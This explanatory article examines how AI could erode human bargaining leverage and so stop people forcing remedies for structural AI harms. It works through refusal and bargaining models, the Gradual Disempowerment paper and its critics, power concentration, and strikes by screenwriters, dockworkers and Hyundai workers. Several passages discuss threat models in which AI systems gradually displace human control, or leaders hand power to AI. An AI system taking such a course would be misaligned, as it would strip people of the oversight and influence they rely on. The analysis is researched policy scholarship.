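# Loss of human bargaining leverage and the correction of AI's structural harms

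## What bargaining leverage is and why correcting a harm can require it

Bargaining leverage is the power people have to pressure a state or a firm by withholding something it needs from them. Workers can withhold labor, taxpayers can withhold revenue, and conscripts can refuse to fight. States and firms have long depended on ordinary people for these things, which gave people a way to force changes that those in charge would not have made on their own.

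Some researchers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end much of this dependence. They fear that people could see clearly what was going wrong and still be unable to make anyone fix it. This differs from the more familiar worries about AI systems that malfunction or that criminals misuse.

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and it shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. On this account, power belongs to a relationship rather than a person. A workforce can therefore lose power over its employer without changing at all, because the employer has found an alternative.

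### A harm with no culprit

Discussions of AI risk often sort harms into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out harms that come from the incentives a technology creates. They proposed identifying these harms by asking whether they would become much less likely if one person or company behaved differently. An accident or a crime usually would, but the danger from what they called structural risks stays about the same whatever any one actor does. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, built a fuller framework for such risks, drawing on research into complex systems.

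A structural AI harm is a harm that results from many actors using AI in individually reasonable ways, with no single culprit or malfunction.

Suppose that most employers in a region start using AI to screen job applicants. The software costs less than a recruiting department, processes thousands of applications overnight and may well be more consistent than tired recruiters. The public agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits also adopts AI, to clear a backlog that has kept claimants waiting for months. Every system works as its buyers intended. But the employers' systems weigh similar signals, so an applicant rejected by one tends to be rejected by the rest. After a year of rejections, these applicants have irregular work histories, and the agency's system gives low scores to people with such histories. Many people lose their income. When they ask for a review, they reach another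 automated system, because the officials who once had the authority to reverse a decision are gone.

No single employer can repair this. One that went back to human recruiters would pay more, and its applicants would still face the same problem at every other employer. A remedy is a change in law, policy or business practice that reduces a recognized harm and requires the powerful to give something up. In this case it would have to cover everyone at once, perhaps through a law that obliges employers and the agency to keep and pay for human reviewers who can overturn decisions.

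### Four steps from harm to remedy

To correct a harm of this kind, people have to notice it, agree on its cause, demand a remedy, and compel whoever can provide that remedy to do so.

The first three steps closely follow a well-known account of how legal disputes begin. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls them naming, blaming and claiming, and illustrates them with asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation had taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury when they came to see their condition as a problem. A worker moved on to blaming by holding the employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible, and to claiming by asking either of them for compensation. If the company refused, the claim became a dispute.

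Structural harms don't fit the blaming stage well. Felstiner and colleagues say a grievance requires someone at fault, unlike a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather or perhaps inflation. The rejected applicants' complaint is somewhat like the second kind. They can still press a demand if they agree on what caused the harm, even without agreeing on who is at fault, and take that demand to a body that can change the rules for everyone, such as a legislature.

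Many harms go uncorrected for reasons other than a lack of leverage. Felstiner and colleagues noted that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early, when people do not recognize an injury or complain only to friends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to regulators who lack resources and competence as another obstacle. Leverage matters at the fourth step, when people have recognized a harm, traced it and asked for a remedy, and been refused.

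### The refusal test

Whether the answer stays no depends partly on what refusing costs. Suppose the applicants' remedy would cost employers and the state an amount C. Refusing it costs nothing unless the refusal provokes people to act together, for instance by striking. Let p be the chance that it does, and L the damage that the collective action would do. Refusal then has an expected cost of p times L, and a powerholder who looks only at costs concedes when

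p × L > C.

Let C be 10 and p be 0.5. If a strike would do damage of 40, the expected damage from refusing is 20, which is more than C, so the powerholder concedes. Now suppose AI can do most of the strikers' work, so the same strike would do damage of only 10, while awareness of the harm and the chance that people will act stay the same. The expected damage from refusing falls to 5, which is less than C, so the powerholder refuses.

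Greater anger would not make the demand succeed either. Even if refusal made a strike certain, the expected damage would rise only to 10, which does not exceed the cost of the remedy. When the strike could do damage of 40, any chance of it above one in four was enough. Campaigns that inform and mobilize people can raise p, the probability of a strike. But if L, the damage a strike could do, is no greater than the cost of the remedy, raising p cannot make the expected damage exceed that cost.

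The test simplifies an idea from research on protest. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on the US civil rights movement, Luders (2010) argued that one can generally predict how a movement's targets will respond by comparing what the movement's disruption costs them with what giving in would cost them. In an earlier chapter, *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders wrote that interests with much to lose from conceding and little to fear from disruption chose to resist. *Dynamics of political protests* applies the same two costs to how states respond to protesters. The economist Neil W. Chamberlain had stated the idea in general terms in 1951, defining A's bargaining power as what it costs B to disagree on A's terms relative to what it costs B to agree (quoted in an entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL).

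The test is a crude description of politics. It treats p and L as known, and it assumes that a concession settles the dispute, when it may invite further demands. It also leaves out repression, which is the use of surveillance, arrest or force to prevent or defeat collective action. A powerholder can use repression to lower p or L. Formal models of revolt address some of these limitations by deriving the conditions under which a threat is credible.

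### How fallbacks divide a surplus

The refusal test covers one demand at a time. Bargaining theory explains how two sides divide everything they can produce together, and it describes more exactly what happens to workers when their employer gains an alternative to them.

The key quantity is each side's fallback, or disagreement point: what it gets if bargaining fails. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the two sides settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If they have equal bargaining power and each values every unit of money alike, the gains must be equal, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are the same. Each side therefore receives

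its own fallback + ½ × (total surplus − both fallbacks).

Suppose a firm and its workers can produce a surplus of 100 together. Without a deal, the workers would get 10 and the firm 20. Agreement adds the remaining 70, which they split equally, so the workers receive 45 and the firm 55. Then the firm buys AI systems that would let it earn 90 without the workers. The two sides would now get 100 in total without a deal, so agreement adds nothing, and the workers' share falls from 45 to 10.

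| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | 100 | 100 |
| Workers' fallback | 10 | 10 |
| Firm's fallback | 20 | 90 |
| Left to split | 70 | 0 |
| Workers' share | 45 | 10 |
| Firm's share | 55 | 90 |

The surplus is as large as before, and so is the workers' contribution to it when they work. Only the firm's fallback has improved, and each unit of improvement reduces the workers' share by half a unit. Before AI, the firm would have lost 35 in a strike, the difference between its share of 55 and its fallback of 20, whereas afterward it would lose nothing.

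The workers' 10 could itself fall. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies bargaining theory to relations between humans and AI and stresses that bargaining guarantees each party only its fallback, which can be worse than what the party had before the two met. For example, if AI owners can outbid everyone else for land and energy, people who refuse a deal are left with less than they once had.

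Mohseni also shows why workers can lack leverage even when a firm needs workers. If the firm can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback. Suppliers can avoid this by controlling the input jointly, as a union does. Emerson had described such coalitions as a way for weaker parties to deny a stronger one its alternatives. So leverage has depended on organization as well as on need. AI resembles a rival supplier that no union can enroll. It may also make organizing harder. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), AI-enabled platforms are changing hiring, pay and performance monitoring faster than workers can organize a response.

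People could in principle keep some leverage after their labor is no longer needed. Mohseni uses "leverage" more broadly, to include any losses that people can impose if bargaining fails, such as damage from a conflict. In Mohseni's model, an AI indifferent to human welfare leaves people as well off as they were before AI only if its dependence on them plus the losses they can impose, both measured as fractions of what it can produce, exceeds the share of resources they need. As output grows, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of it, so this second kind of leverage also fades unless people's ability to do damage keeps pace. The model concerns AI with its own goals, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it.

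### Awareness, rights and goodwill

People often expect publicity to be enough because they assume leaders will fix a problem once they know about it. The economist Albert Hirschman made roughly this assumption in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond when a firm or a state serves them worse. He treated the decline as accidental and assumed those in charge would want to reverse it. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) drops that assumption and reaches a much harsher result.

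Clark and colleagues analyzed a game in which a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. She can submit, protest at some loss to herself, or exit, which means withdrawing her cooperation in any way, such as emigrating, moving her savings or working less. If she protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her, and she then decides whether to exit. Reasoning backward from that last decision, they showed that the government returns the benefit only if it values her continued cooperation at more than 1 and she would do better by exiting than by submitting. Getting people organized may be necessary, they wrote, but it is "far from sufficient."

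They illustrated the point with East Germany, where most people had stayed quiet for decades and the regime looked secure. In May 1989 the border between Hungary and Austria opened, which gave East Germans a way out. Large protests followed, and the regime, which turned out to depend on its citizens, opened the Berlin Wall. The earlier quiet had been a poor guide to what people wanted and how much the government needed them. Citizens can also be quiet because they are powerful. In an extended version of the game, a government that depends on citizens who can leave does not take the benefit from them, so they have no reason to protest. A gradual loss of leverage might therefore go unnoticed until a government refused something it would once have granted.

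A structural AI harm begins without anyone intending it, so it initially looks more like Hirschman's case. But once the employers and the agency know what their systems are doing together, leaving those systems unchanged is a choice, and an attractive one if the remedy is expensive.

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, a 2022 reply to Clark and colleagues, Schoppa objected that their model leaves out what happens to people who cannot exit. Schoppa argued that trapped people have the strongest reasons to organize, and that their protests also inform leaders about where they have gone too far and what needs fixing. This is a good reason to doubt that exit is the only source of influence, but it is less reassuring about AI. Much of Schoppa's case concerns states in which the government "needs to maintain the support of the governed," and whether governments would still need that support is in dispute.

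Nobody has to compel a powerholder who wants the remedy. In the refusal test, goodwill lowers the net cost of conceding. When the strike had become too weak, its expected damage was 5 and conceding cost 10. If officials themselves valued the return of human review at 6, the net cost would fall to 4, less than the expected damage, and they would concede. Officials who valued it at more than 10 would act without any threat.

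A formal right adds a penalty for refusing, but only if someone might enforce it. Suppose the applicants had a legal right to human review, and a court was likely enough to enforce it that refusing carried an expected fine of 6. Together with the 5 from the strike, that makes 11, and the powerholder concedes.

### The argument in premises

The case for concern can now take a compact form:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them.
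2. AI removes the need.
3. Nothing else compels institutions to serve people.
4. So harms that people recognize go uncorrected.

The first two premises come mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on the use of AI, repeats the warning that governments will become far less responsive once they no longer need their citizens' support. An undated forum essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, applies the reasoning to strikes, which lose their power if withdrawing human labor barely reduces national production.

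The conclusion holds only for remedies that an institution would not choose freely, because the people running it may want to provide a remedy even if nothing compels them to. The second premise can hold without full automation, a condition in which machines do every economically valuable task more cheaply than people. The need for people only has to fall far enough that the institution loses less by refusing them than by providing the remedy, and for an expensive remedy that could happen early.

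Some critics dispute the second premise. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that limits on the total amount of AI may leave well-paid work for most people even if AI is better at every task. Most replies, though, dispute the third premise, on the grounds that votes, courts, social norms or property ownership protect people whether or not anyone needs their labor. *How to Count AIs* (2026), for example, relies on humans keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Under the refusal test, an official who expects to lose the next election over the applicants' treatment has something to lose even if the applicants aren't useful as workers.

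The forum essay's answer is that such institutions developed in industrial societies and may not work the same way once the underlying balance of power has changed. Mohseni argues more precisely that laws that still bound the strong after everyone else had lost leverage would protect people, but someone or something would have to enforce them, and the outcome would then depend on how much the enforcer cared about the people being protected.

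## The gradual disempowerment account of 2025

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest statement so far of the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A version appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

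Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, whereas earlier accounts of AI catastrophe mostly described a sudden takeover by a system that seeks power. In their account, the loss requires only that machines become better or cheaper than people at the work each institution depends on, and that the people running those institutions keep choosing the machines. It could happen without a jump in capability or an AI system that plots against people.

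### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy, a state or a culture aligned when it broadly produces what people want. They distinguish two kinds of alignment. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting a government out or refusing to buy a product. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's need for human labor and thought, and it works even when nobody intends it. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, however its ministers feel about them. An official who receives an abhorrent order can delay, leak or refuse it, and a leader who knows this will give fewer such orders.

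The implicit kind may matter more, in part because the explicit kind depends on it. Shoppers steer production only while they have money, which most of them earn as wages. Voters can remove a government only if officials, police and soldiers carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that earlier technologies, however disruptive, mostly left people better off because economies, states and cultures could not thrive without human participants.

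*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the importance of implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This also weakens the argument, because existing societies can't be compared with one that lacks it. Modern states do support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. But those people vote and have relatives whose work the state still needs, so their treatment is weak evidence about what would happen if nearly everyone were in their position.

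### The six claims

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* runs through six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because these systems rely on human labor and thought.
3. As the systems rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
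4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The claim about existing bad rewards doesn't depend on humans losing leverage. A company that profits from compulsive use of its app may employ some people who hold back out of conscience, but an AI system it trains to maximize use will hold back only if someone trains it to.

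The rest of the argument depends on how well each system can function without people. In the economy, past machines replaced workers at particular tasks, and those workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues call AI a "unique disruptor" because it could compete with people at almost any task, including the ones they would otherwise move to. Workers would then no longer receive most of the income. People would lose influence as employees and managers, and as customers too, because their spending would be a smaller share of the total.

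Culture has so far depended on people to invent ideas, pass them on and live by them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out, because communities that adopted it could not feed or defend themselves. If AI systems do the work and produce most of the writing, art and conversation, a culture could flourish while its human members do badly.

A state that can get its revenue, security and administration from machines depends less on its people. Delegating legal and political work to AI weakens the connection between state and people further. Politicians may use AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain what existing law requires. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments might in time view human decisions as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized."

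The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, even if they grow richer. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure what they need to live or protect themselves. Suppose people receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income. If output grows to 1,000 and they receive 100, they are relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen from 60% to 10% even though their income has risen by two thirds. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if the owners of the other 900 units bid up the prices of land, energy and food until 100 units no longer buys enough of them.

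Relative disempowerment can be enough to stop people from correcting harms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence. It counts surviving people's disempowerment as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence, so people who had lost most of their power but could still force its return would not yet be permanently disempowered.

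### Would people notice and coordinate?

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that such a slow process would give people time to notice and stop it. They doubt that noticing would be enough, because people would have to fight back through the state, the market and public opinion, and the pressure to replace people acts on all three.

Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people with AI to lose their place to those who don't. A firm that keeps its human staff out of principle loses business to competitors that automate, and a minister who insists on human officials may end up with a slower department than those of rival countries. To escape this, people need a rule that binds everyone, which requires a government willing to impose it and a public willing to demand it.

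Firms that replace people with AI see their profits rise. A law that protected human work would cost them money, so they spend part of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. This spending can defeat or weaken the law. The firms then automate further, their profits rise again, and they have more to spend the next time someone proposes a remedy.

Take the job applicants whom automated screening had shut out of work. Officials were ready to concede to them while a strike that would do damage of 40 had an even chance of happening and the remedy cost only 10. Now suppose the employers use some of their savings to fund politicians who oppose mandatory human review. Officials who support it would lose that money, which raises their cost of conceding to 15. The employers also pay for a campaign that presents human reviewers as slow and biased, and the chance of a strike falls to 0.3.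 The expected damage is then

0.3 × 40 = 12,

which is less than 15, so officials refuse.

At this point, the workers' labor is still as valuable as before. But employers keep automating during the delay, until a strike would do damage of only 10. After that, even a strike that was certain to happen would fail. The numbers are invented to illustrate why timing matters. Spending on influence can block a remedy while people still have leverage, and automation can then remove that leverage during the delay.

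Two other effects could strengthen this feedback loop. A government that draws more of its revenue from AI profits has more to lose from any law that reduces them. AI also gives states new ways to shape what people believe and do, which could make it harder for people to organize. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

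In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedbacks that reinforce the risk. People who feel threatened by a technology organize against it, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and as American screenwriters did in 2023, when they bargained and struck for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier generations were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of employment protection and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States.

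The account does neglect resistance, and the possibility of resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But resistance may not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from them. However, Jedlička also points out that Kulveit and colleagues give little space to revolt and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it, even though their argument depends heavily on that assumption.

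Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, raised a different doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique that drew replies from Kulveit and others. He asked why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another good if they reinforce one another and start out good. People who kept their economic power could use it to keep their influence over culture and the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that economic and cultural power are tightly coupled but thought they could just as easily go wrong together.

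Mutual reinforcement strengthens whichever shift comes first, so we cannot predict the direction of change from it alone. A tax that gave the public a large share of AI profits would also give the public money to defend the tax. The same tax could fail if it were proposed later, after the firms that would have to pay it had grown rich enough to block it.

### What the argument rests on

Kulveit and colleagues offer no formal model and no measurements of how much influence people have lost. Some steps in their argument rest on things that already happen. Firms replace workers with cheaper machines, companies spend money to influence legislation, and some products exploit their users' weaknesses. Even Davidson accepts the last of these and gives TikTok as an example. Historical evidence on taxes, wars and revolts can support or undermine the premise that dependence on people made institutions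 serve them.

Other steps are analogies. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state living on AI profits to neglect its citizens, much as researchers have found in rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. In their account of culture, they treat ideas as competing and spreading somewhat as organisms do. The last steps, in which the loss extends to all of humanity and becomes irreversible, are extrapolation. Jedlička faults them for projecting existing trends forward while taking people's present attitudes for granted.

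*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of disempowerment, measuring how far individuals rely on a chatbot. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. In a validation test, more than 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted moral judgments in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000, while mild cases of each appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Because privacy limits confined the study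 to single conversations, it asked whether people understood their situation and acted on their own values within it, and by that standard even a prisoner can be empowered. Heavy users can keep their bargaining leverage if their skills are scarce, and automation can take all of it from workers who never use a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes the scenario in that paper as more permanent and structural than what it measured.

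### Everyone, or everyone except a few

Davidson accepts much of the argument as it applies to ordinary people. Once a state no longer needs its citizens' work, it has less reason to put their interests first. Others call this the "intelligence curse." Power could then concentrate in a fairly small group of capital owners, executives and officials. But Davidson disputes that this group would lose power too, unless AI is misaligned.

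Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and Davidson thinks perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI systems served them and told them the truth, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose control. These people would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish cheating later. Davidson guessed that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, was about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Davidson also argued that people could live on income from capital and that much of the response could wait until the problem developed.

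Davidson then tried to build the best case for the other side, imagining a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs and hundreds of powerful people who distrust one another. No bloc can check that a rival's AI will honor an agreement without inspecting its code and training data, which the rival refuses to allow. Meanwhile, ideologies spread that deny anything valuable is being lost. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected but still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

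Kulveit replied that AI systems could be "aligned" in the sense of doing what their developers want and approve, and gradual disempowerment could still happen without leaving a few people in charge. Only a far more ambitious kind of alignment, with what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, would rule it out. Kulveit also rejected the view that a few dozen people control states and large companies, arguing that the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders end up approving decisions they did not make. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to fight.

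Kulveit's example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a large say in the charges and could spend the proceeds. It still acts in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in what it does. Another commenter objected that kings had been forced to give up their power rather than losing it through gradual, unnoticed change. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The objection seems right, and it makes the monarchy a poor model for a process that nobody forces. The monarchy is a better example of leverage, since later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

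Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the goals of their AI systems. The co-author who had defended mutual reinforcement replied that some leaders might see it coming and accept a deal that left them rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI take over afterward. Anyone who took such a deal would gain an advantage in the meantime, which would put pressure on others to do the same. Even leaders who all stood to gain from cooperation might fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson thought this story still involved misalignment, because otherwise leaders could hand power to AI that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, and they did not settle the point.

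Research on power concentration starts from the outcome that Davidson considers more likely. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes three processes that could feed one another. Small groups could use AI to seize control of institutions, AI could make some people rich enough to sway or bypass governments, and most people could lose the ability to understand events and organize. A decline in the number of people needed for large projects underlies all three. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has had to persuade many others that it was at least tolerable, but AI workers could make that unnecessary.

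In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar described how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but party insiders pick the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. These voters are disempowered only in the relative sense, but they could still have no candidate who would correct a harm the oligarchs preferred to leave alone.

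Hadshar does not treat this as inevitable. Competition might put equally capable AI in many hands, and the interview raises the possibility that AI tools will help the majority coordinate faster than ever. But such tools, like any campaign that mobilizes people, would not increase the damage that collective action could do.

Concern about whether structural harms will be corrected therefore does not depend on all humans losing power. If the rejected applicants cannot put enough pressure on the people who could help them, they cannot force a remedy, even if several hundred people remain firmly in charge. Davidson's reasons for expecting leaders to protect themselves don't help the applicants either. Leaders with truthful advisers would act against a process that threatened them, but automated hiring that shuts other people out of work does not threaten leaders.

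Who holds power still matters for remedies granted voluntarily. If a few people held power, one of them might want to help, or rival factions might compete for public support. 80,000 Hours notes that most of today's powerful people would lose out to rivals if power became extremely concentrated, which gives them a reason to resist it. If no human controlled the institutions, nobody could grant a remedy, even if everyone wanted it.

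## What firms need from people as workers, customers and neighbors

Firms need people to do their work, buy what they sell and accept their buildings nearby. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to weaken strikes, boycotts and people's refusal to work in industries they consider harmful, since those industries could use AI instead. But AI can replace a worker much more directly than it can replace a customer or a town's permission to build.

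### How much a strike can stop

The damage a strike does depends on how much the firm can produce without the strikers. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of machines and labor. A common one is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Here Y is output, K is the quantity of machines (including AI) and L is the quantity of labor (in the refusal test, L stood for damage). The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of machines in production. The number r, which is at most 1, measures how easily machines and people can replace each other, with higher values meaning easier substitution.

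Let K and L both equal 1, so output is also 1, and let r be 0.5. In a total walkout, L drops to 0 and output becomes a². If machines and labor have equal weight, a is 0.5 and output falls to 0.25, a loss of 75%. If automation has raised a to 0.95, output falls only to about 0.90, a loss of about 10%.

The firm also stops paying wages during a strike, which reduces the owners' loss. If each worker is paid what the last worker hired adds to output, the usual assumption for a competitive labor market, the owners' income is a before the walkout and a² during it. They lose half their income when a is 0.5 but only 5% when a is 0.95, a loss they can bear for a long time.

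If r is negative, however, machines can't produce anything without some labor. When r is −1, for example, the labor term becomes (1 − a)/L, which grows without limit as L approaches 0 and drives output to 0. A total walkout would therefore stop all production, even if a is 0.95.

It has to be nearly total, though. The table gives the share of output lost when everyone leaves and when the firm keeps or replaces a tenth of its labor.

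| Ease of substitution (r) | Weight of machines (a) | Loss if 90% of labor leaves | Loss if all labor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 7% | 10% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 82% | 100% |
| −1 | 0.95 | 31% | 100% |

In the last row, keeping a tenth of the labor limits the loss to 31%. So even when machines can't fully replace the strikers, automation can make a strike easier to break, because a few managers or substitutes can keep most of the plant running.

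The formula leaves out how long a strike lasts. Carmakers have unsold cars and studios have finished shows, so a strike may cost them little in its first weeks, and a long strike gives them a chance to find or build substitutes.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Firms combine many tasks, and machines can take over some of them long before others. Suppose a port employs 1,000 people, and the operator automates everything except crane repair, which takes 20 technicians. Closing the port used to take a strike by most of the workers. Now the 20 technicians can close it by themselves, and the other 980, if they still have jobs, can't close it even if they all strike.

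Strikes are less likely to correct structural harms when only 20 crane repair technicians can close a port, because the operator can buy them off cheaply. If a closed port costs it $5 million a day, paying each technician an extra $200,000 a year costs less than one day's strike. The technicians could strike on behalf of applicants whom automated hiring has shut out of work, but they would be risking their own jobs for people they may never meet. The operator also has a strong reason to automate crane repair next.

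The staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had this kind of leverage in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. The board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but without its staff the company would have been worth very little. The employees also had somewhere else to go, the condition that makes protest effective in Clark and colleagues' model. The episode shows how much power indispensable workers can have. But these employees used it to restore a leader, and many had a financial stake in the company's survival, so the episode is not evidence that workers will use such power to help outsiders.

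These workers also can't count on staying indispensable. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, published in July 2026, describes an experienced software engineer who now calls the job "more like an AI manager." One AI agent writes the code, another tests it, and the engineer reviews the result. The article argues that workers displaced by AI can't unionize because their jobs disappear before they come to see themselves as a group. Tech workers have been slow to form unions. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff organized within days without a union, which suggests that being needed can matter more than already having an organization.

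### Three disputes over machines

In contract talks in 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the union for Hollywood's screenwriters, proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The writers then went on strike for 148 days. They won rules on AI and minimum staffing for writers' rooms, according to Rutgers SMLR, a school of labor relations. In a statement reprinted by NYC CLC, New York City's federation of unions, the union's negotiators credited "the leverage generated by your strike."

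The rules protect writers' pay and credit more than they limit AI, which studios may still use. Under the contract, AI doesn't count as a writer, so a studio can't hand someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite, as WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains. Studios must also tell writers when material they provide contains AI-generated text, according to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The union only reserved the right to argue that they could not.

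The 2026 contract keeps all of these gains until May 2030, according to a WGA summary. If a company licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system that generates content, it must now notify the union, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers. This is a modest addition, since the studios were already offering discussions in 2023.

In 2026 the WGA spent much of its effort rescuing its health fund, which rising medical costs and a shortage of jobs had strained. The WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the union accepted a four-year term in return for larger contributions. Hollywood's actors also ratified a four-year deal in June, with protections against AI-generated performers. Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that a walkout never seemed likely. The WGA attributes the lost jobs to a contraction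 of the industry and does not blame AI. Still, its AI rules apply to the scripts that studios commission from its members and don't require studios to commission more, so writers could keep every right they won in 2023 and still have less power to win new ones.

US dockworkers got results faster. Tens of thousands of them closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after employers offered raises of about 62% over six years. The threat of another strike in January 2025 then led to an agreement that restricts port automation until 2030. Much of the difference in speed may be because a closed port disrupts its customers within days, while studios can keep releasing finished shows for months.

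In 2026, the union at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor planned to use a strike to win job protections against the humanoid robot Atlas, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). Partial strikes over pay and automation began in July. In August the union held its first full strike in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). Estimates of the damage vary widely. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put it at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales, while Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) put it at more than 1 trillion won.

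Workers won a monthly raise of 100,000 won, about $74, in a deal approved by about 62% of those voting. The company had offered 80,000 and the union had first asked for 149,600, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a hostile account from the far left. Lee reported that Hyundai also agreed to keep the union informed about new technology and to add 500 technical workers to its Korean production lines over two years. The reported terms put no limit on robots. It is too early to know whether Hyundai will keep these promises. The World Socialist Web Site points out that the company has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade and that the first 200 new workers won't arrive until the second half of 2027.

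The union could stop production in Korea, but Hyundai planned to deploy Atlas robots in its factories abroad. If those factories eventually run with few workers, Hyundai will have a better fallback the next time its Korean employees strike.

### How much firms still depend on labor

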